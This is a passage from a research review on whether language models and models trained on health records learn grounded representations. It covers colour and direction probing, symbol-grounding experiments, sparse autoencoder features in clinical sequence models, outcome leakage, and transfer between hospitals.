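Colour suits such experiments because psychologists have measured how similar colours look to people. CIELAB, a standard colour space, uses three numbers to describe a colour's lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The distance between two colours in this space corresponds roughly to how different they look.

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with the vectors that BERT and other text-trained models produce for 18 common colour words. The colours came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. For every pair of words, the researchers compared the similarity of the two vectors with the similarity of the colours that people had given those names. When the words appeared in matched sentences such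 as "the skirt is red", the rank correlation for BERT was at most 0.24. Static word embeddings reached 0.23, and simple co-occurrence counts reached 0.11 to 0.17.

Abdou and colleagues also fitted a linear map from the vectors to CIELAB. After they subtracted the score on a control task with shuffled colours, the map explained 76 percent of the variation for BERT, 72 percent for the static embeddings and 70 to 72 percent for the counts. These scores look much better, but most of each could come from the survey itself, because each chip's vector was the average of the vectors of the names people had used for it. Even if "red" and "orange" had random vectors, a chip that 40 people called red and 11 called orange would get a distinctive mixture, and a map fitted on similar chips could place it between the two colours. The shuffled control cannot detect this, because shuffling also breaks the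 link between a chip's names and its colour. The comparison of word pairs doesn't have this problem, and BERT did hardly better on it than the static embeddings.

Results for newer models are similar. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) studied descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal" in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The match between the models' colour representations and CIELAB was weak, peaked in the early layers and mostly disappeared by the last layer. It was three to four times stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour word. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, for example, it peaked at 0.40 with such a word and 0.10 without, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

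Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn how people talk about colour rather than how colours look. Shared words may explain much of even the early match. In equal-sized samples, the match was strongest before the first layer for three of the five text-only models. At that point, the vector for a description is just an average of fixed token vectors, so two descriptions that both contain "green" will have similar vectors, and they usually describe similar colours.

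### North in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model can apply a word to a small world described in text after seeing only how related words apply. For directions, the world was a grid of 0s with a single 1, and the model had to say where the 1 was. The prompt might label several grids "north", "east" or "northeast", then ask about one whose correct label was "south". For colours, the world was an RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue.

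A model could answer correctly from memory, since many tables on the web pair colour names with RGB codes. Patel and Pavlick therefore also rotated the worlds. They compare this to being lost in the woods when someone points east and tells you it is north. You will then conclude that south is to the west. Here is a rotation by 90 degrees, next to an invented example of shuffled labels.

| Position of the 1 | Original | Rotated | Shuffled |
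| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | north | west | north |
| Right | east | north | south |
| Bottom | south | east | east |
| Left | west | south | west |

Suppose the prompt gives only the labels for "north" and "east". In the rotated world, "north" is on the right, so "south" must be on the left. A model that had memorised the usual map would label the left "west". In the shuffled world, the opposite of "north" is "east", so knowing how the words usually relate doesn't help. A model that uses those relations should do about as well in the rotated world as in the original, and badly in the shuffled one.

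GPT-3, the largest model tested, fits this pattern. The table shows how often its top answer was correct for words missing from the prompt.

| Words | Original | Rotated | Shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positions, such as "left" | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Compass directions | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Colours | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The much smaller GPT-2 models mostly did no better than guessing among words of the right kind. When the prompt showed only the four main directions, GPT-3 also did about as well as guessing on cases like "northeast", getting 12 percent right.

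*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the equal scores for colours in the two worlds, and takes those scores as a sign that GPT-3 had learned the structure of colour space. But a simpler strategy would also work after rotation. The prompt always included red, green, blue and three other main colours, and the scoring accepted "blue" for "pastel blue". A model could therefore score points by copying the name of the nearest colour code in the prompt. When Patel and Pavlick required the exact name, GPT-3 scored only 0.19, though still better than the 0.08 it scored with shuffled labels. The direction words are better evidence, because copying from the prompt could not produce the missing word.

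The experiment also shows that GPT-3 had learned from its training text how "north" relates to "south", but not which way "north" points on a grid. It applied "north" to the right-hand edge as readily as to the top. The examples in the prompt, which were also text, supplied the orientation.

Later models are much better at using direction words. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, asked 28 models questions such as which direction the lake is in for someone walking along its east shore. The best, OpenAI's o1, answered 92 percent correctly, compared with 60 percent for the best model a year earlier. Accuracy still varied with details that should not matter, such as whether the person was walking or riding a unicycle.

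Sidhu and Hockenmaier (2026), in *Grid Spatial Understanding*, tested whether models can keep track of a frame of reference that turns. Suppose a traveller starts at (0, 0), facing up the grid, and follows the route "right 2, forward 1". If the directions are fixed, the route ends at (2, 1). If they turn with the traveller, "forward" now means further right, and the route ends at (3, 0). When the task was to describe a route, GPT-4o got 89 percent right with fixed directions and 67 percent with turning ones. Gemini 3 Pro got every route right in both. These tests measure skill with direction words. They don't repeat Patel and Pavlick's control, because they don't withhold any of the words or give them new meanings.

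Models can also adapt their hidden states to an arrangement of words that ordinary text would not suggest. In the task used in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), words stand for places on a layout such as a 5 × 5 grid, and the model reads the words along a random walk between neighbouring places. As the walk gets longer, the hidden states for the words increasingly match the layout. But the paper reports that models have trouble using what they learn this way.

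### A scene and what the child says

In these experiments, the researchers chose the examples that connected words to a world. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, asked whether a model can learn these connections from ordinary next-token training. (This is not the group that trained models on logical formulas.) They used CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with young children. The transcribers often noted what was happening, such as a child taking a book from their mother.

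The researchers trained small models from scratch and gave every word two tokens, one for scene notes and one for speech. The "book" in a note and the "book" that a child says had unrelated numbers in the model's vocabulary, so the model could learn to connect them only from the training text.

The test used 100 common nouns. In one example, the scene says that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the probability of the spoken "book" as the next token, then replaced the book in the scene with something else, such as a toy, and measured it again. They express the results as surprisal, −log *P*, which is lower when the model gives the word a higher probability. The *grounding information gain* is

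*G* = (average surprisal with a mismatched scene) − (surprisal with the matching scene)

averaged over ten contexts for each word. Suppose the spoken "book" has a probability of 0.02 after the matching scene and 0.005 after a mismatched one. With natural logarithms the surprisals are 3.91 and 5.30, so *G* is 1.39, which means the matching scene made the word four times as likely. In the transformers, the gap between the two conditions grew throughout training.

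Wu and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned which tokens often occur together. For each noun, they counted the 512-token stretches of training text that contained both of its tokens, and measured how well the logarithm of that count predicted the noun's gain. The prediction improved early in training and then got worse, while the gain kept rising. They conclude that co-occurrence cannot fully explain the gain.

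That conclusion is too strong if "co-occurrence" means surface statistics in general. Suppose a model needs about 50 shared stretches to learn a pair. Early in training, a noun with 2,000 shared stretches would be ahead of one with 60, so the count would predict the gain. Later, the model would have learned both pairs equally well, and the count would no longer predict the gain, even though the model had learned both from co-occurrence. The result does show that the strength of the link stops following the raw count. A harder test would keep the two tokens for some nouns apart throughout training, so that the model had to connect them through their relations to other words.

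### Which attention heads carry the link

The attention step in each layer is divided into heads, which each bring in their own selection of information from earlier positions. Wu and colleagues looked for heads that carry information from the matching scene token to the position just before the spoken word. They estimated how much each connection between positions affected the prediction, and called a head an *aggregate head* if at least 30 percent of its effect came from the connection between those two positions. In the 12-layer transformer, these heads were mostly in layers 7 and 8, and the model's intermediate predictions began to improve markedly around layer 7.

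They then switched these heads off by setting their output to zero. As a control, they switched off an equal number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the surprisal of the spoken word.

| Training steps | Aggregate heads (average) | No change | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
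| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

At the end of training, switching off about seven heads raised the word's surprisal by 0.85. If surprisal was measured with natural logarithms, this cut the word's probability by more than half. Switching off random heads did nothing. Another group of heads, in layers 3 and 4, collected information from earlier words at the scene token, but the model did no worse without them.

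This is good evidence that the model uses the aggregate heads. But the result is partly expected, because the researchers selected heads that already appeared to affect this prediction, and random heads are an easy comparison. The table also reports surprisal rather than the gain, so it doesn't show whether the heads matter only when the scene matches. A more specific intervention would swap the information the heads carry from a scene with a book for the information they carry from a scene with a toy. If the heads transmit the link, the model should then predict that the child will say "toy".

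Quigley and Maynard ask whether a mechanism like this contributes to success now, and whether training retained it because of that contribution. Switching the heads off answers the first question. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account requires a positive answer to the second. The number of heads grew as predictions improved, which fits a positive answer, but other things also change over 20,000 training steps.

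The effect also appeared in Mamba-2, a state-space model, but hardly at all in a one-directional LSTM, an older type of network. An LSTM reads one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a running summary, so when the child speaks, the book in the scene is available only through that summary. A transformer can go back to the scene token itself and select it by its content, which Wu and colleagues think the LSTM cannot do. Mamba-2 also keeps a fixed-size summary, so compression alone can't explain the LSTM's weak result. Mamba-2 probably does better because it writes to and reads from its summary in a way that is mathematically close to attention. In the LSTM, the co-occurrence count predicted the gain better and better, but the gain stayed small. The LSTM seems to have learned which words go together without being able to use the particular scene it is given. Larger or differently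 trained LSTMs might do better.

### From scene words to photographs

In the CHILDES experiment, the scene is a second set of words. If the researchers had swapped the scene token for "book" with the one for "shoe" throughout the data, the model would have linked the spoken "book" to the token for "shoe" just as strongly, and every score would have been the same. The model links symbols to other symbols, and Wu and colleagues concede that the experiment can naturally be viewed as a study of "symbol binding". Harnad would see another dictionary, in which symbols are defined only by other symbols. On the historical view, the scene tokens are connected to real books through the transcribers who saw them, but the rest of the text is connected in the same way.

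Wu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, DINOv2, turned each photograph into a grid of vectors. The language model received these vectors in place of the scene words. DINOv2 had learned from images alone, so its vectors could not contain information from captions. For the mismatched condition, an image generator painted over the relevant object. The matching photograph again made the right word more likely, though the effect was smaller.

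The researchers also found heads that carried information from the object's part of the photograph to the position before the word. With a threshold of 70 percent, they counted about 34 such heads at the end of training. Switching these off raised the surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. So some of the increase comes from general damage, but most of it is specific to these heads. Even with no heads switched off, the model was far from naming objects reliably, since a surprisal of 7.69 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 2,200 if the logarithms are natural.

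Unlike a scene word, the picture of the horse can affect the model without anyone describing the horse, because light from the horse produced the pixels. With photographs, swapping "book" and "shoe" also makes a difference, since pictures of books resemble each other in ways that pictures of shoes do not. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this is still sensorimotor grounding, not referential grounding. A blood sugar reading in a health record falls somewhere between a scene word and a photograph, because it reaches the model as a token but comes from a measurement of the patient's blood.

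Adding pictures to a model's training doesn't automatically change how it handles words. In preliminary tests, Abdou and colleagues found no major difference between text-only models and models also trained on images. Sidhu and Hockenmaier found that earlier training on images gave no general benefit on their grids. The result of the photograph experiment depends on the model having the particular scene available when it chooses the word.

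### Swapping the outcome of an action

A single picture is often enough to show what "horse" means, but not what "open" means, because "open" describes a change. In *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pairs of images showing a scene before and after an action, each with a sentence describing the action. The model began with some visual training but no knowledge of language. They trained it both to predict the sentence from the two images and to predict one image from the sentence and the other image.

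Predicting images helped with verbs more than with nouns. It also sped up learning for verbs that name a result, such as "slice", more than for verbs that name a manner, such as "pet". When half the training was on sentences and the mixture included both kinds of image prediction, the model needed about 28 percent fewer steps to learn result verbs, but only about 5 percent fewer to learn manner verbs. By the end of training, however, both kinds of verb had improved by similar amounts.

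The more relevant test swaps the outcome. Ma and colleagues took two examples that began with the same image but had different actions and results. They kept the first image and the sentence, and replaced the final image with the one from the other example. If the model uses what happened in the scene, the original verb should become less likely. For each word *w*, they measured

*D*(*w*) = (surprisal with the swapped outcome) − (surprisal with the correct outcome)

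They compared each model with a control whose image-prediction training used the wrong sentences. For each starting image, they swapped the action descriptions among its possible outcomes, so the control received the same pictures and sentences but learned false pairings. Its training on predicting sentences was unchanged. The original models had a higher *D* for both verbs and nouns in every comparison, so the benefit must come partly from learning which action leads to which result, not just from extra practice with images.

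This control improves on a count of co-occurring tokens because it keeps the same elements and changes only how they are combined. Its one serious weakness is that an image generator produced the final pictures in the swap data, using instructions based on the action descriptions. A picture of a sliced banana therefore partly reflected what the generator had already learned about the word "slice". Training with image prediction also improved word prediction on real videos, where no generator produced the outcome, but the swap test would be more convincing if it used those videos too.

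## Models trained only on coded health records

A model trained only on coded health records gets dated lists of codes, without the sentences explaining words that a language model can read. One patient's list might contain I10 (high blood pressure) at age 48, E11 (type 2 diabetes) at 55 and H36 (damage to the retina caused by another disease) at 63. Some of these models also receive data on drugs and test results. In one of them, the token `LAB:HBA1C:Q4` stands for a result in the second-highest fifth on the HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the past few months. The model receives only the token's number in its vocabulary, not the readable name.

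ICD-10 arranges its codes in a hierarchy. Codes E10 to E14, for example, are all forms of diabetes and belong to the chapter on hormonal and metabolic disorders. Thukral, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models*, point out that most models trained on health records treat the codes as unrelated symbols. They added the hierarchy to two models and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, the better model's AUC rose from 0.699 to 0.711, and no AUC in the study rose by more than 0.026. Perhaps the records already contain most of the information the hierarchy provides, although Thukral and colleagues note that readmission depends on much besides diagnoses.

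A code also reflects more than an illness. *ClinVec* (Johnson, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) notes that staff record many codes for operational reasons, and that insurance rules, national policy and local practice affect which codes they use. Staff normally record E11 only after someone has tested the patient, so a model could predict the code partly by learning who gets tested.

### Vectors from code counts

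Researchers were extracting medical relations from codes alone before they had large transformers trained on health records. In *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data*, Beam, Kompa and colleagues (2020) computed one fixed vector for each of 108,477 medical concepts, a set they called cui2vec. They used insurance claims from a US health plan with 60 million members, 20 million clinical notes and 1.7 million journal articles. For each pair of codes in the claims, they counted the patients who received both within 30 days, then compressed these counts into vectors with the methods used for word embeddings.

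They tested the vectors on pairs of concepts with a known relation, such as two diseases that often accompany each other. A pair counted as found if its vectors were more similar than 95 percent of random pairs of the same kind, so 5 percent would be found by chance. One method, trained on claims that contained only diagnosis codes, found 73 percent of the pairs of accompanying diseases and 56 percent of the pairs in which one condition causes the other. The best method for journal articles found 59 and 83 percent, respectively. Codes therefore worked better for accompanying diseases and articles for causes, though the two sources didn't cover the same concepts. Counts of joint diagnoses should be good at finding accompanying diseases, since these are by definition diseases that patients tend to have together.

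Johnson and colleagues computed vectors for codes from a graph of published medical knowledge instead of patient records. These vectors did better than cui2vec on a test of matching diseases to their symptoms. They are not affected by one hospital's recording habits, but only because people had already written down how the codes relate.

A model can also learn the order of a scale from records. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on hospital data in which each test result takes two tokens. The first names the test, and the second is one of ten shared tokens that show which tenth of the range the value falls in. The tokens don't indicate that the seventh tenth is next to the eighth. After training, their vectors lay in the right order when the researchers plotted the two directions of greatest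 variation. This shows that the model learned an order, but not that it learned more than which tokens occur in similar contexts, because Karkada and colleagues derived the same kind of result, the circle of months, from word counts.

### Delphi-2M

*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delphi-2M, a transformer with 2.2 million parameters. The researchers trained it on 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a study that recruited volunteers in middle age and linked them to their health records. Each person's sequence lists their diagnoses, drawn from 1,256 possible ones, and their death if it occurred, with their age at each event. Only the first occurrence of each diagnosis is included, so a second heart attack isn't recorded. The model also receives each person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking,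 but isn't trained to predict them. The researchers added "no event" tokens to each sequence, about one every five years, so that the model could update its predictions during healthy periods.

An ordinary language model predicts only which token comes next, but Delphi-2M also predicts when. It gives every possible event *i* a rate λᵢ. The probability that event *j* comes first, and the average wait for the next event, are

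*P*(*j*) = λⱼ / Σλᵢ and average wait = 1 / Σλᵢ

Suppose one person's yearly rates are 0.03 for E11, 0.01 for gout and 0.06 for everything else. These add up to 0.10, so the average wait for the next event is ten years, and there is a 30 percent chance that it will be E11.

The model's AUC averaged about 0.76 across diagnoses when tested on UK Biobank participants it had not trained on, comparing people of the same sex and similar age. It fell to 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead. Shmatko and colleagues then applied the model, unchanged, to 1.93 million people in Danish registries. Its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 on the matching UK test, and it tended to do well on the same diseases in both countries (a correlation of 0.76).

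Shmatko and colleagues also plotted Delphi-2M's vectors for the codes. Codes from the same ICD-10 chapter mostly lay close together, although the model's input doesn't include the chapters. The two main types of diabetes formed a group with the eye and nerve damage they cause, which ICD-10 places in other chapters. But each code has one fixed vector, and the researchers say the grouping purely reflects which codes occur together. Vectors like those of cui2vec capture such relations without a transformer, so the plot is poor evidence that Delphi-2M represents anything about patients beyond these co-occurrences.

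To find out which past codes affect a prediction, they used SHAP, a method that here involved replacing codes with "no event" tokens in many combinations and measuring how the predicted rates changed. In one person, a series of digestive diagnoses had raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Some of that increase may reflect the investigation that led to the cancer diagnosis, since doctors often record several provisional diagnoses before a final one. Across the cohort, a cancer code raised predicted mortality for years, while the effect of septicaemia, a severe infection of the blood, soon fell almost to nothing. Direct estimates of death rates from the data showed the same difference. The model had therefore learned a real difference between the courses of the two diseases, but SHAP only changes the input and doesn't show how the hidden states represent that difference.

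Delphi-2M can also generate whole life histories. A copy trained only on 400,000 of these histories reached an AUC of 0.74 on real patients, so the generated histories must preserve much of how diagnoses depend on each other. By contrast, two small models trained on records of HIV treatment and dangerously low blood pressure generated records with realistic values for each variable but unrealistic relations between variables (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2025, *Limits of Generative Pre-Training in Structured EMR Trajectories with Irregular Sampling*).

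UK Biobank combines diagnoses from questionnaires, family doctors, hospitals and registries, but it doesn't have every source for every person. If a person's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Delphi-2M, which was trained on this data, learned the pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates ten times higher, on average, in people who already had another diagnosis from a hospital. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93 percent of cases, the predicted rate was eight times higher. People who have been in hospital are more likely to become seriously ill, which may explain part of the difference, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of these associations come from incomplete records. The source of the data also explains some of the groups in the plot of code vectors.

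Recruitment introduces another bias. People had to be alive to join the study, so the data contain no deaths before the age at which they joined. The study also recorded their smoking, drinking and body mass index when they joined. If the tokens for these had kept their true dates, the model could have learned that death becomes possible once someone's smoking status is recorded, even for people who had never smoked. The researchers therefore moved the tokens by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They accept that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and weight.

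### What a code alone would lead one to expect

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) trained a related model of about the same size on 5.1 million first diagnoses from 502,383 UK Biobank participants, then examined its internal representations. The model fills in masked codes instead of predicting the next one, so it can use later events as well as earlier ones. Its top prediction for a masked diagnosis was correct 18.3 percent of the time. Unlike Delphi-2M, it receives each code's ICD chapter as an input, so finding the chapters in its hidden states would be weak evidence that it had learned them from patterns in the records.

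The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each of the model's two layers and obtained 7,712 active features. When they replaced a layer's hidden states with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction stayed the same at more than 98 percent of positions.

The difficulty is in deciding what a feature represents. A feature that fires only on E11 will mostly fire in older people with high blood pressure, because those are the people who have E11. Describing it as a feature for "diabetes with high blood pressure" would credit the model with a distinction it may not make. Antal and colleagues therefore calculate how often a context, such as another diagnosis, should accompany a feature if only the codes it fires on mattered:

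expected share = Σ π*ₜ* *B*ₜ

Here π*ₜ* is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on code *t*, and *B*ₜ is how often the context accompanies that code in the whole cohort.

Suppose 75 percent of a feature's activation falls on E11 and 25 percent on H36, the code for retinal damage. If kidney disease accompanies 20 percent of E11 events and 40 percent of H36 events, the share expected from the codes alone is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 25 percent. If the observed share is also 25 percent, the feature adds nothing about kidney disease beyond those codes, even if only 5 percent of the cohort has the disease. Like Garg's floor, this calculation shows what a simple input could achieve by itself.

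One feature has 98.6 percent of its activation on K21, the code for acid reflux. If it fired on reflux in general, about 31.2 percent of its activation would come from patients whose records also contain K29, the code for inflammation of the stomach or duodenum. In fact, 99.6 percent comes from those patients. The model therefore represents reflux differently depending on whether K29 is elsewhere in the record.

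This is still a distinction between records. The rule "the code is K21 and the patient has K29" predicts when the feature is active with a score of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. A one-line program could apply that rule without representing the patient's stomach. The medical explanation is also uncertain. Doctors who examine the stomach with a camera may find both conditions at once, so the feature could partly mark patients who had that examination.

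Most features stay close to what their codes would predict. For 2,037 features, a rule about the current code is enough to describe when they fire. For only 17.5 percent of these, some other diagnosis accompanied the feature at a rate more than five percentage points from the expected one. Another feature fires on psoriasis, and its activity correlates with genetic variants near a region known to affect psoriasis risk. The model received no genetic data, but people with the psoriasis code tend to carry those variants anyway. Antal and colleagues do not claim that the feature picks out a genetic subgroup.

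One feature's activation is concentrated on 1 July, and self-reported diagnoses account for 98.6 percent of it. Participants often can't give an exact date for an old illness, so someone fills one in. The model receives the date but not the source of the diagnosis. Like a feature for a disease, this feature therefore carries information about something outside the model's input, in this case how the data were assembled. A researcher who saw only that certain diagnoses peak in July could easily mistake the pattern for a seasonal illness.

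### Editing records and adding features

Antal and colleagues tested several features by changing the record and running the model again. A feature for the date 1 July always switched off when they moved events from that date to 15 June, and it switched on in 90.6 percent of cases when they moved other events to 1 July. A feature for appendicitis in young people switched off in all 51 records in which they changed the patient's age to 60.

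The researchers inserted an earlier K29 into 128 records, and the reflux feature switched on in 98.4 percent of them. They then tried deleting K29 from another 128 records, but only 42 of these had an earlier K29 to delete. The feature stayed on in 68.0 percent of the 128, or 87 records. Since 86 of those were unchanged, it must have switched off in 41 of the 42 edited records.

These edits show what activates a feature, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, the researchers hid a diagnosis and added a feature's direction to the hidden state. Adding the direction for asthma, reflux or appendicitis raised the score of the matching code, and subtracting it lowered the score. Adding a direction also raised its code's score when the hidden diagnosis was something else. A direction that only promotes a code would have the same effects. The features were already inactive at the hidden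 positions, so subtracting their directions did not switch them off. A more informative test of the reflux feature would check whether it changes predictions that should depend on having both conditions.

The features also depend partly on the autoencoder that finds them. The researchers trained the autoencoder three times on the same transformer. Of the features active at least 100 times, 53.0 percent had a match in at least one other run. This figure counts a recurring feature once for every run it appears in. If each distinct feature is counted once, 29.9 percent recurred. The reflux and July features appeared in all three runs.

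Such features can also let recording habits influence a medical prediction. Antal and colleagues trained a classifier to identify people whose prescriptions suggested that their depression had resisted treatment. Its AUC was 0.643, compared with 0.625 for a classifier that used ordinary summaries of the same histories. They listed ten of the features that contributed most reliably to the first classifier's score, including features for anxiety, back pain and obesity, but also one for diagnoses recorded by family doctors and one for events dated 1997 to 2005.

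### From single tokens to patterns

*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied FlatASCEND, a 14.5-million-parameter model that reads test results and drugs as well as diagnoses. Its vectors for test results have one part for the test and another for the level, so it starts with more structure than Delphi-2M. The researchers used data from intensive care patients at a Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV) and 208 US hospitals (eICU), and from outpatients (INSPECT).

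They trained autoencoders at ten depths. In the outpatient model, the share of features that fired on a single type of token fell from 45.7 percent at the input to 0.5 percent at layer 6, while the average number of types per feature rose from 2.9 to 29.9. One intensive care feature responded most to high troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, and to a high white blood cell count and electrolyte replacement. Another responded to three kinds of sedating or pain-relieving drug that patients on ventilators often receive together.

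Sainsbury and colleagues describe this as a progression from token detectors to clinical concepts. The later features do combine more tokens, but a feature can do so without representing a concept. Attention mixes information from earlier events into every later hidden state, so some spread across token types is expected. The study has no equivalent of Antal and colleagues' expected values to separate this spread from a medical pattern. The sedation feature is easy to interpret, but it tracks what staff do for very ill patients, who may have quite different diseases.

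Sainsbury and colleagues found that only 21 percent of layer-6 features recurred across all three random seeds, compared with 42 percent at the input. The TRAIL-UKB figure is 53 percent, but the two results are closer than they appear because Sainsbury and colleagues required a match across all three seeds. The nearest equivalent in TRAIL-UKB is 36.8 percent, although the two studies also matched features in different ways. Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features as illustrations.

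They also tested whether the model uses its features for a known drug effect. Warfarin slows blood clotting, which raises a test result called the INR. If certain features represent a high INR, removing them should reduce the rise in INR that the model predicts after warfarin. An autoencoder rebuilds hidden states imperfectly, so simply inserting its output would disturb the model even without a deliberate change. The researchers therefore added only the difference that the edit made:

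*h*′ = *h* + *D*(*z*′) − *D*(*z*)

where *z* is the original list of features, *z*′ is the edited list and *D* is the decoder. This reduced the background noise about 86-fold. The table shows how the warfarin effect changed in each experiment.

| Experiment | High-INR features | Random features (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 |
| Layer 6, difference only | −0.010 | +0.037 |
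| Layer 9, difference only | −0.039 | −0.022 |
| Layer 9, stronger edit | −0.140 | −0.055 |

The change was expected to be negative, but it was both negative and larger than the average for random features in only two of the four experiments. It never fell outside the range that random features produced, so the results were not formally significant. In earlier work, the researchers had measured the warfarin effect itself at 0.052. The strongest edit to random features would therefore be enough, on average, to eliminate that effect, which suggests that such edits cause a lot of general damage.

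### When the record gives away the death

Predicting which patients die is a weaker test of whether a model tracks their condition than it seems, because a complete hospital record often contains the answer. Entries near the end of a stay may show that staff stopped treatment or ordered comfort care because they expected the patient to die. A classifier that uses those entries is mostly repeating the staff's conclusion, a problem called outcome leakage.

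Sainsbury and colleagues compared classifiers that used whole records with classifiers that used only an early window of each record. The inputs were FlatASCEND's hidden states, the autoencoder's features, or a bag of tokens, which counts how often each token occurs and ignores order. The table gives the AUC for predicting death.

| Patients and records used | Bag of tokens | Hidden states | Features |
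| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU, first 48 hours | 0.827 | 0.880 | 0.871 |
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.864 | 0.914 | 0.836 |
| INSPECT, first year (deaths over three years) | 0.785 | 0.800 | 0.697 |
| eICU, whole record | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.998 |
| MIMIC-IV, whole record | 0.945 | 0.975 | 0.997 |
| INSPECT, whole record | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.929 |

With whole records, the features look almost perfect in intensive care, with a score of 0.998. In the early windows, they do worse than the hidden states in all three datasets, and worse than the bag of tokens in two. The researchers removed the token for death from the token counts, but they don't describe removing it from the model's input sequences. If it stayed in, that would help to explain the high score with whole records.

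The bag of tokens can serve as the floor for Garg's results. With a ceiling of 1, the hidden states close 31 percent of the gap between floor and ceiling in eICU and 37 percent in MIMIC-IV, but only 7 percent in the outpatient data. The outpatient figure is based on 41 deaths, so it could easily be zero. In intensive care, the hidden states seem to contain information that the token counts don't, such as the order of events or how they combine. But even in intensive care, a 48-hour window includes the last hours of anyone who dies within two days, unless the researchers exclude those patients.

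Diagnosis codes can leak later information too. Burkhart and colleagues leave them out of their hospital model because trained staff assign them after discharge, from the completed notes. A model that received such a code at the start of the stay would be given conclusions that the doctors had reached only by the end.

### The illness or the hospital

If a model has learned about disease, its predictions should still work at hospitals that keep records differently. Burkhart and colleagues trained their model on records of patients from a Boston hospital, fitted simple classifiers to its hidden states after the first 24 hours, and applied them to patients in Chicago.

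| Outcome | AUC in Boston | AUC in Chicago |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.783 | 0.651 |
| Later move to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 |
| Later use of a ventilator | 0.853 | 0.610 |

Predictions of death were barely less accurate in Chicago than in Boston, while predictions of a move to intensive care became little better than chance. Death means the same thing in both cities, but whether a patient moves to intensive care also depends on free beds and local rules. The Chicago records also date from the COVID-19 pandemic, when both the patients and the rules had changed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the hospital's usual practices. When the researchers trained the whole model further, first on Boston outcomes and then on a small Chicago sample, its AUC for intensive care in Chicago rose to 0.766.

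Delphi-2M's performance dropped only slightly on Danish data, which is similar evidence that it learned more than the quirks of UK Biobank. The Danish diagnoses come from hospital records, so knowing that a person has some hospital data should be much less useful there. But a test in another country can't expose medical habits that both countries share. If doctors in both check the eyes of patients who already have the type 2 diabetes code, E11, the code for retinal damage will tend to appear sooner in those patients than in people with undiagnosed diabetes. The expected values in TRAIL-UKB have a similar limit, because they come from the same records as the features. They separate what a feature adds from what its codes already imply, but what it adds can still reflect either an illness or a medical habit.

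Shmatko and colleagues found that a single HbA1c blood test predicted diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from a person's whole history of diagnoses. HbA1c has an advantage here because doctors use it to diagnose diabetes, but the result still shows that the codes leave out much of what matters about a patient's blood sugar. Delphi-2M's input does not include HbA1c, and Shmatko and colleagues did not probe the model's hidden states to find out whether they track HbA1c.

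## General language models reading clinical notes

In the data used to train a model on patient records, E11, the code for type 2 diabetes, appears only as one token among other codes. A general language model has usually trained on encyclopaedia entries, research papers and patients' forum posts about type 2 diabetes long before it receives a clinical note. Its training text also includes sentences explaining that a "myocardial infarction" is a heart attack, what causes it and how doctors treat it.

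A model that learns this way depends on published text, which can differ a lot from what doctors write in notes. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) compares the two for 100 medical abbreviations. "AFIB" (atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat) is common in both. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) occurs 10,766 times in discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital dataset. But only about 12 documents in Dolma, an open training corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, use it in that sense. Of the models tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could expand it. So a general model can misinterpret a patient's note even if it has learned a good deal about the patient's disease.

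### A direction for each chapter

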